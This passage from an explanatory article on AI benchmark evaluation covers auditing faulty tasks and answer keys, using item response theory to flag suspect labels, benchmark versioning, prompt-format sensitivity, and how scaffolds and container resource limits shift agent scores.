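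The researchers had one AI agent collect evidence on each task, including user reports and transcripts. A second agent proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The benchmark's maintainers then decided whether to accept each repair. They repaired 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark.

In 57% of the 28 tasks, the instructions and tests did not match. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In 29%, the memory, time or other resources were too limited for a correct solution to run reliably. Some tasks had more than one fault. The task `query-optimize` asks for a faster database query. According to the Terminal-Bench release notes (2026), the instructions asked for one database language, PostgreSQL, while the tests required the output of another, Spark SQL. Buchanan and colleagues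 add that the tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions never mentioned.

The researchers ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on the old and new versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but the ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.958. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code gained the most and rose three places. Most of the change came from five repaired tasks, whose pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%. Before the repairs, agents had often produced valid solutions to these tasks that the tests rejected.

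The two weakest combinations scored lower after the repairs. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were classed as hard, so weak agents still couldn't solve most of them. Some repairs also made the tests stricter, so wrong solutions lost credit. We should expect an audit that looks for both kinds of fault to lower some scores.

AI auditors were useful for deciding where to look, but not reliable enough to work alone. They flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired. This overlap somewhat overstates the auditors' accuracy, because the maintainers used their findings to help decide which tasks needed repair. In a separate check on 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, people reviewed every task, including those the auditors had passed. Twelve of the 14 flagged tasks had faults, but the auditors missed a wrong reference answer, a grader that could give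 different verdicts on the same work, and a question with two plausible answers.

### Wrong answers in expert exams

Question-and-answer benchmarks can have wrong answer keys, even though they have no software to break. Experts wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which span many subjects, to challenge the best models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists check every question, answer and worked solution. They also had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for strong disagreements between models and experts. In-house experts then made the final decision.

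Reviewers approved 668 questions as written. For another 1,143, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose or combined them. The other 689 remain uncertain, often because nobody could settle an unstated assumption or find a suitable specialist. Many of the corrections affect only the worked solution, which isn't used in grading, so fewer than 1,143 of these questions had wrong answers.

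One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model would accept the drafts if both models were identical. The answer key gave less than 100%, because different computing routines on a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, and a model that gave that answer would have been marked wrong.

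Scores on HLE rose by about 8 to 12 points after the corrections. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, they rose by 30 to 40 points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. The ranking of the seven models in the main results barely changed. The corrections also made the models look better at judging their own answers, because a model that is 95% sure of a correct answer appears overconfident if the key is wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops one of the models they tested, but that model gained no more than the others.

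A larger claim comes from a September 2026 study of six physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine answers from GPT-5.6-Sol that the original graders had rejected. On the four benchmarks where they could see the grader's verdict on each question, they reviewed 250 rejections:

| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Task errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
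|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's physics questions | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Model errors caused less than 5% of the rejections. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and lists three possible times, but gives no distance, speed or other data. The model replied that the answer could not be determined, and the grader marked it wrong. PHYBench's grader measures how much editing would turn one formula into another. The key for a question about a rope gives the tension as √6P/18. The model gave P/(3√6), which is equal, and scored zero.

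Two people reviewed 196 of the rejections and disagreed on how to classify 56 of them (29%), which a third review then settled. In 34 of the 56 cases, one reviewer chose task error and the other chose grader error, so neither blamed the model. The other 22 disagreements (11% of the 196) were about whether the model was at fault. The reviewers had seen the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which could have influenced them.

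The corrected scores warrant more caution than the table. On HLE's physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47% to 79% after the researchers dropped 86 of the 202 questions for task errors, leaving 116. The model had failed all 86 in the audit run. Removing 86 failures from 202 questions would by itself raise a score of 47% to about 82%, which is enough to account for the whole increase. Dropping defective questions is right, but the physicists did not review the 104 questions that the model had passed, some of which may be just as defective.

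The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the physics of materials, is more convincing because experts reviewed every question, regardless of how the model had answered, and used the same grading method throughout. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%.

On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the jump is larger and harder to explain. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had reported 32% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the physicists derived their own for 56 of the problems. By those answers, the model scored 83% on the uncorrected questions. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to grading differences. Without the official answers, nobody else can check whether the original grader or the new answers were wrong. Some support comes from Anthropic, which had experts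 correct 31 of the problem statements and then measured 88% for its own Claude Fable 5.1.

### Using scores to find suspect answers

Expert time is expensive, and a benchmark may have thousands of questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help reviewers decide which to check first. It uses many models' results to estimate the ability of each model and the properties of each question. Stronger models should be more likely to match the key on a sound question, so the key is suspect if they are less likely to match it.

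A version with four parameters per question gives the chance that a model with ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. On a sound question with four options, c might be 0.25, because weak models can guess, and d should be close to 1.

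If a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of −2, 0 and 2 have a 34%, 63% and 91% chance of matching the key on a sound question. If the key is wrong, the strongest models choose the correct option, which the key doesn't list, so d falls to 0 and the chances become 22%, 13% and 3%. A result in which only the weakest model matches the key is about 16 times as likely when the key is wrong as when it is correct. With three models, this could still be chance, but the same trend across a hundred models would not be.

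*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied this to 114 models and seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions. It fitted the formula to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and ranked questions by how much better the second version fitted. A check of the 200 most suspicious questions found that 95% had wrong labels. The check relied on GPT-5.4 to combine several models' judgements, so it may share those models' blind spots.

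Many of the bad labels came from automatic rules. One rule always marked a short answer as better than a detailed answer with a planted error, even when the short answer was so brief that the detailed one was still more useful. Other bad labels were mistakes that designers had copied from earlier benchmarks, and some were on questions that had no single best answer.

The method also raised suspicions about Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers. This model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests that it had seen those labels or that its training was tuned to the benchmark.

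The method needs many models' results on each question, not just their total scores. These are public for SWE-bench Verified, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page fits a simpler version of the formula to 134 systems' results on all 500 tasks. The method also can't rank a question that every model gets wrong, because strong and weak models score the same on it, so auditors have to inspect those questions separately. A sound question that misleads only sophisticated models would look just like one with a wrong answer key, so the ranking can only suggest what to review.

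### Repairs and version numbers

Once reviewers have confirmed a fault, they can repair the task, remove it or mark it as uncertain. A repair should make the instructions and the grader agree without changing what the task tests. For the pylint task, the instructions could tell the model to write a function called `get_annotation`, which would make the task fair but give away part of the solution. SWE-bench Pro's designers took this approach by adding a "requirements" section to each task. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticizes these sections for often including details that the tests never check. Rewriting the test so that it checks only the finished diagrams is usually better.

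Each repair also raises the question of what to do with existing scores. Terminal-Bench, which is now on version 4.0, uses its three-part version numbers to answer it:

| Part of the number that changes | What the maintainers changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | Anything the agent works with, such as tasks, prompts, data, tools or resource limits | Rerun the models |
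| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The grader, for example to relax a test that is too strict | Regrade the old attempts |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, unreliable reference solutions or fixed versions of outside software | Reuse the old scores |

Under these rules, evaluators who rewrote the pylint test would only have to regrade the existing patches, but if they added the function name to the prompt, they would have to run every model again. In HLE, correcting a wrong answer key requires only regrading, but adding a missing assumption to a question requires new answers. Regrading is far cheaper, but it is possible only if evaluators have kept the models' full answers or patches. If they pin some outside software to one version, they can safely reuse old scores only if the earlier runs used a version that behaved the same way.

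The 4.0 update fixed 19 tasks, removed eight, and changed resource limits. Two of the removed tasks had become too easy, two had public solutions, two caused models to refuse, and two had problems that the maintainers couldn't resolve. The maintainers called it 4.0 instead of 3.1 because scores from the old and new versions are not comparable.

Readers need the version number as much as the maintainers do. Opus 4.6 scored 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 than on 2.0, so a reader who didn't know the versions could think the model had improved.

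## Writing the prompt and testing other wordings

A model's score can change when evaluators change the prompt, even if the task is sound, the answer key is correct and the new wording means the same thing. Evaluators should therefore measure how much the score depends on the prompt they choose.

### One question in several formats

Here is an easy question in three formats:

```
Format 1
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
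A) Venus
B) Mercury
C) Mars
D) Earth
End your reply with "Answer:" and a letter.
```

Format 2
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(1) Venus; (2) Mercury; (3) Mars; (4) Earth
Response:

Format 3
Pick the best answer. Which planet is closest to the Sun?
[A] Mercury
[B] Earth
[C] Venus
[D] Mars
Reply with "Option" and a letter.
```

A person who knows the answer would get all three right. A model's score can differ between them because the format changes the model's answer or whether the grader finds it. A rule that searches for "Answer:" and a letter works for Format 1, but it would mark "2", "(2) Mercury" and "Mercury" wrong, though all are natural replies to Format 2.

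Some evaluators avoid misreading the model's reply by not having it write one. Instead, they look at the probability the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and count the most probable option as its choice. The format can still shift these probabilities, and the most probable option may differ from the answer the model would have reached by writing out a reply.

The punctuation around an answer label can affect a model's score. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 formats that combined different labels, punctuation and separators. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and some models' software splits "(A)" into "(A" and ")". The prompt then never contains the plain "A" that the model is supposed to output. Four of the seven models scored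 lower with formats like this. Scores varied least for Gemma-3, whose software always keeps the letter separate.

Format 3 also moves Mercury to the top of the list, which helps a model that favours the first option. Rosenthal and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the options, but the rankings still changed with the format. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked second to last when the options were labelled with lower-case letters in brackets, and first when they were labelled with upper-case letters followed by full stops. The two formats also used different separators between options.

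Many benchmarks put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer to give, so evaluators also have to choose the examples, their order and the separator between them. Telling the model how to phrase its answer can also affect scores. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond fell when that instruction was removed.

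### How far scores have moved

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the capitals, spacing, punctuation and numbering in the prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. The median gap across tasks and models was 7.5 points, though this compared only ten formats per task.

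In one task, the model had to decide which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the version with colons was somehow steering the model to wrong answers.

Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. These models are now old, and Sclar and colleagues mostly scored them by comparing probabilities, so the 76 points are not a reliable forecast for current models.

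Later studies still found large effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the solved examples in the prompt, which is normally a line break. They tried 30 characters on MMLU. Gemma-2-9B's scores ranged from 31% to 60%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 64% to 80%. GPT-4o had the widest range, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an @ sign, but most of that range comes from the question mark and the colon (49%). With every other character, GPT-4o scored between 61% and 79%.

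Telling Qwen2.5-7B which character separated the examples raised its average score by 14 points. This suggests that some of its errors came from misjudging where one example ended and the next began.

Other prompt changes affect how much the model reasons before answering. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting methods on six models and seven benchmarks. The baseline, a standard prompt from Stanford's HELM evaluation framework, did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Using the best of the five methods for each model raised scores by about six points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain came from asking for reasoning, which raised the average score with a structured prompt from 61.4% to 66.2%. Prompts optimised by a program that searched for better instructions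 or examples averaged only 66.3%.

This helps explain the biggest changes in the comparisons. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34% to 21% with the standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%, effectively a tie. o3 Mini gained little from the instruction to reason because it reasons before answering anyway, whereas Claude wasn't reasoning under the standard prompt. The best-prompt scores are slightly inflated, however, because each is the highest of several results on the same test questions.

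The largest changes in ranking occur among embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six of them on 11 datasets, with about 40 prompts for each. Any of the six, even the one that came last with the default prompts, could come first overall if it got its best prompts and the others got their worst. That would require one party to choose everyone's prompts. A developer who could choose only its own model's prompts would have less influence, but bge-large still rose from fifth to third when it used its best prompts and the others used the defaults.

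### The dispute over the cause

Some of these differences might come from the grading rather than the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They graded the answers first with the usual rules and then with an LLM judge, which decided whether a reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual rules. With the judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point.

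Rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Three students checked a sample of the answers, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

But on multiple-choice questions, this experiment changed two things at once. The "usual method" compared the probabilities of the options, while the LLM judge graded replies the models had written. The improvement could therefore come from letting the models write their answers, from reading those answers more flexibly, or from both. An LLM judge also isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule that recognised equivalent formulas gave a rank correlation of 0.96, and the judge barely changed it.

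The result was also weaker on the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, where using the judge raised the correlation for the same four models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for all seven models, but the three extra models are commercial and were probably well ahead of the others, and models with very different scores are easy to rank consistently.

How well does this explain the other studies?

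| Study | How it scored answers | Could grading explain the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Mostly by comparing probabilities | Much of it, probably |
| Su and colleagues | Probabilities for open models, text matching for GPT-4o | Possibly a large part |
| Aali and colleagues | HELM's usual grading for every prompt | Not the gain from reasoning, but perhaps some of the rest |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Short written labels | Probably only a small part |
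| Kostiuk and Enevoldsen | Directly from the models' numbers | No, there is no written answer to match |

Hua and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model related to those in Sclar's study. The standard deviation of its scores across prompts fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge graded its replies. Scoring also mattered in Sclar's study. Changing one detail of the format moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when Sclar and colleagues matched the text of the reply, but in only 11% when they compared probabilities.

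The GPT-4o result in Su's study is especially open to doubt. The standard rule for extracting its answers failed, so Su and colleagues wrote their own. If a question mark between examples led GPT-4o to phrase its answers differently, the new rule may have missed them too. Regrading those replies with a judge would show whether it did. To grade the open models the same way, the evaluators would also need to let them write replies.

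In Aali's study, reasoning clearly changes the answers themselves. Some other gains are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40% to 56% on GPQA when the researchers put the same instruction in a more structured layout. Also asking for reasoning did not raise the score further. The layout may have helped the model think, or it may just have made the answers easier to extract.

Rosenthal and colleagues report that failure to follow instructions doesn't explain their results, and the missing "A" is a plausible cause within the models. Answer matching cannot explain the results for embedding models. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tested both open and commercial models, also found that changes that preserved meaning cut scores by up to about 21% and could account for up to half of the variation in performance.

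Rigid grading seems to explain much of the most extreme variation on multiple-choice questions, but not all sensitivity to prompts. If a score drops sharply with a new template, the grader is the first thing to check. Reading 20 of the newly failed replies will often show whether the model gave worse answers or the grader failed to extract correct ones.

### Stable scores can hide changing answers

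A model's average score can stay stable across prompt templates even when its answers to individual questions change. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, Gemma-2 was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the sampled GPQA Diamond questions. On the other 48%, whether it was right depended on the template, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the average.

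Meincke and colleagues found the same with politeness. They asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with "Please" and 100 times with "I order you". The success rates on some questions differed by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the averages across the whole set differed little. An evaluator who only wants the average can therefore mostly ignore the choice of wording, but it matters to a company that will ask the same few questions thousands of times.

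Recent reasoning models may also have more stable average scores. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 198 questions, repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one, though it can matter a lot for agents.

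The prompt may still have had an effect, because a true difference of two or three points would be very hard to detect in a range that chance alone can produce. The result also comes from only one model on one benchmark. In Rosenthal's study, the small models GPT-5.2-nano and GPT-5.2-mini each varied by about four points over the 48 formats. But mini beat nano in all 48, because it was about ten points better on average.

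### Which prompt to use

The simplest choice is one fixed prompt for every model. It takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, and it is the right choice if the claim is about a product that will always use that prompt. The firm with the bug reports, for example, should test the prompt its engineers will use. For a general ranking, giving every model the same prompt may still favour some of them.

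Another option is to give each model its best prompt. This suits claims about what a model can do with skilled use, and tests of dangerous abilities, because someone who wants harmful help can try many wordings. The comparison is fair only if testers put similar effort into finding a good prompt for every model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most published scores for the models they tested were above the median for the prompts they tried. They point out that this can happen without intent to cheat, if developers report the prompt that worked best during development.

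The best prompt is also hard to identify. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. Even with 200 questions per sample, no prompt came first in more than three of the five samples. For one model on MMLU, each of the five samples had a different top prompt.

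Testing several prompts and reporting the highest score tends to exaggerate the chosen prompt's accuracy. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tests each on a separate set of 100 questions. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 79%. The exaggeration is usually smaller if all the prompts get the same questions, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. In both cases, evaluators can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

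Du and colleagues also suggest penalising prompts whose results vary. They score each prompt as

m − z × s / √K,

where m is its average accuracy over K samples, s is the standard deviation and z sets the size of the penalty. With z = 1 and samples of 50 questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new samples of GSM8K from 23% to 31%. With samples of 100, it lowered accuracy from 29% to 27%, so it is a reasonable precaution but no guarantee.

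The third option is to average over many prompts. This is the most natural choice for a general-purpose model, since users will phrase their requests in many ways. It requires more model runs, and the result depends on which prompts are included. Forty prompts that people might write are more informative than forty strange ones. An average over prompts with strange separators, for example, mostly measures how well a model handles those separators.

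### Reporting the mean, spread and worst case

An evaluator who wants results over many prompts can proceed as follows:

1. Describe the prompts that the claim covers, such as requests that ordinary users might write, and collect or generate a pool of them.
2. Remove near-duplicates and any prompt that changes what the task asks for.
3. Check that the grader can read the answers that each prompt produces.
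4. Draw a random sample of prompts before looking at any scores, and use the same ones for every model.
5. Publish the prompts and their number along with the results.

Suppose there are I prompts and J questions. Let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question j correctly with prompt i, and 0 otherwise. The score for prompt i is its average over the questions,

Sᵢ = (1/J) Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ,

and the summary figures are

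mean = (1/I) Σᵢ Sᵢ

spread = highest Sᵢ − lowest Sᵢ

worst case = lowest Sᵢ.

Trying more prompts can widen the spread and lower the worst score, but it can never narrow the spread or raise the worst score. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by at least five points in about 17% of tasks. Quantiles are less affected by a single odd prompt. The 5% quantile is the lowest score that at least 5% of the prompts score at or below. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest reading it as the performance a user with no skill at prompting might get, the median as typical performance and the 95% quantile as what an expert might get.

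Running every prompt on every question is expensive. With 100 prompts and MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, each model would have to give 1.4 million answers. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, tests a small share of the combinations and estimates the rest. It picks them evenly, by repeatedly taking a prompt with the fewest tests so far and pairing it with a question that also has few. It then fits a simple form of item response theory, the method that auditors can use to find wrong answer keys:

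P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is how well prompt i works for this model, and βⱼ is how difficult question j is. PromptEval can also use features of the prompts, such as whether they contain colons, to improve its estimates of θᵢ. The estimated score for a prompt combines real and predicted results:

Ŝᵢ = λᵢ × (accuracy on the tested questions) + (1 − λᵢ) × (average predicted probability on the others),

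where λᵢ is the share of questions that the evaluator tested with prompt i. If the model gets 7 of 10 tested questions right, and the formula predicts an average of 64% on the other 90, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.64, or 64.6%. After doing this for every prompt, the evaluator calculates the mean and quantiles from the estimates.

On MMLU, PromptEval could accurately estimate the quantiles of performance across 100 prompts using the same number of tests as running two prompts in full. The median needed the fewest tests, while the extremes, which matter for judging the worst case, needed more.

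The formula assumes that a better prompt helps on every question, but the "Please" and "I order you" results show that this is false for some questions. Errors on individual questions can cancel out in a prompt's average, and PromptEval did well when Polo and colleagues compared its estimates with full results on three benchmarks. But its mathematical guarantee applies only if the formula is correct, so running a few prompts in full is a useful check.

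Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 prompts on 15 open models. Scores averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects varied fairly little between prompts, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, most models' scores typically varied by about ten points. Someone choosing a model for law questions alone therefore has more reason to test several prompts than someone comparing overall averages.

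### Two models that swap places

The results that Su and colleagues published for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU show how much the choice of summary can matter:

| Separator or summary | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing bracket | 40.6% | 36.6% | Llama |
| Ampersand (&) | 33.7% | 46.3% | Gemma |
| Line break | 52.0% | 54.0% | Gemma |
| Mean of all 30 separators | 39.8% | 43.4% | Gemma |
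| Best case | 52.0% | 60.2% | Gemma |
| Worst case | 33.7% | 30.8% | Llama |
| 5% quantile | 34.1% | 34.8% | Gemma |

An evaluator who used only closing brackets as the separator would conclude that Llama was four points better, while one who used only ampersands would put Gemma ahead by nearly 13 points. Gemma leads with 21 of the 30 separators and has the higher mean, but its scores have a spread of 29 points, compared with 18 for Llama.

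Llama's advantage in the worst case depends on one character, the question mark in the prompt that gave Gemma its lowest score, 30.8%. With 30 prompts, the 5% quantile is the second-lowest score, and by that measure Gemma is slightly ahead.

If a product will always use line breaks, only the line-break row matters, and Gemma leads by two points. If users might separate their examples in any of these ways, the mean is more useful, though it should give common separators more weight than rare ones. These scores also come from comparing probabilities, so before choosing a model it would be sensible to check whether the gaps remain when both write their answers.

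## Fixing the scaffold, computing resources and model access

When a model works as an agent, its score can depend on the scaffold, the computer running the task and the service hosting the model. Besides the prompt, the scaffold determines which tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can still read. The computer has limited memory, and the service may cut off the model's replies. The score therefore measures the model and scaffold together under particular limits, and evaluators need to hold all three constant and report them.

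### One model with different scaffolds

Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Epoch AI does not state whether these are percentage points or relative changes. For a model that scores 60%, a 15-point increase would give 75%, and a 15% relative increase would give 69%. Even the smaller increase, nine points, is larger than the rise in the benchmark's best reported score in the six months before OpenAI's first audit.

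Larger differences appear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. An agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out what its actions do by trying them. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed on their first try, and 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, uses for official scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model's input still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest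 messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI then turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

A more elaborate scaffold raised the same model's score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.4% on the public games. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Anyone building a scaffold can also practise on the public games. Still, a second attempt at some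 games is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", it can use its developer's features for keeping reasoning and compacting history. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold.

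| Model | Standard scaffold | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of scaffold changes which model comes first. Claude leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard scaffold and trails it by about two points with an adapter. Claude's score in the adapter comparison, 97.7%, comes from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't name the scaffold but lists adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini.

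The same column of that table lists a standard-scaffold score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and an adapter score of 99.95% for GPT-6. A reader comparing the two would credit GPT-6 with a gain of 92 points, but the gain was 55 points when both models used the standard scaffold.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the harness (another word for scaffold) too much credit. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, even on the public games, where its official score was higher. GPT-6 Astra reached nearly 100% with the same kind of help, so much of the improvement came from the model.

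The scaffold can also change how much other settings matter. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings. An evaluator who tested only with the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort barely affects performance on these games.

### When more memory changes the test

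Evaluators usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with a share of a computer's processors and memory. The container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit above which the system shuts it down. If the two are equal, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes how the company ran into this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic had guaranteed containers that amount and allowed them no more, while the leaderboard's host let them exceed it temporarily.

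Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no ceiling at all, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. These are the results for three of the settings:

| Ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise |
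| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Errors fell by 5.3 points in total and the success rate rose by 6, but these changes happened at different stages. Raising the memory ceiling to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but had little effect on the success rate, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on course to solve the task anyway. Most of the rise in success came above that ceiling, so it can't be explained simply by fewer crashes.

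Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4. Avoided crashes could account for less than half of that gain, even if every one had become a success. The rest came from agents using methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

One task, `bn-fit-modify`, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data science software. This works when the memory limit is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task favours models that use resources sparingly or models that make good use of heavy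 tools.

The effect went in the same direction for the other Anthropic models the company tested, but its size varied, so the ceiling can change the gaps between models as well as their scores. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. There, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

Anthropic suggests treating leads of less than three points on agent benchmarks with scepticism until evaluators have documented and matched their setups. That is a sensible rule for benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, but the error can be larger than three points. Scores at Anthropic's own extreme settings differed by twice that much.

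### Choosing the limits

Giving every container a huge amount of memory would prevent crashes, but it would be expensive. eunomia-dev's *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured the resources that Claude Code used on 144 software tasks. A fixed allocation either left 93% of the capacity unused or caused the system to kill runs, losing minutes of work that could not be reproduced exactly.

Anthropic recommends setting the guarantee and the ceiling separately for each task, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount passed this test and removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. With only a few runs, though, almost any ceiling would pass, because noise would hide a real difference of several points.

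Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the limits on time, memory and processors. They ran the tasks with generous limits, then looked for a reasonable setting that did not affect the final results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The score is therefore a better measure of whether an agent can finish a task at all, but a poor guide to how quickly it works. A firm that needs a fix within half an hour would have to test with a shorter limit.

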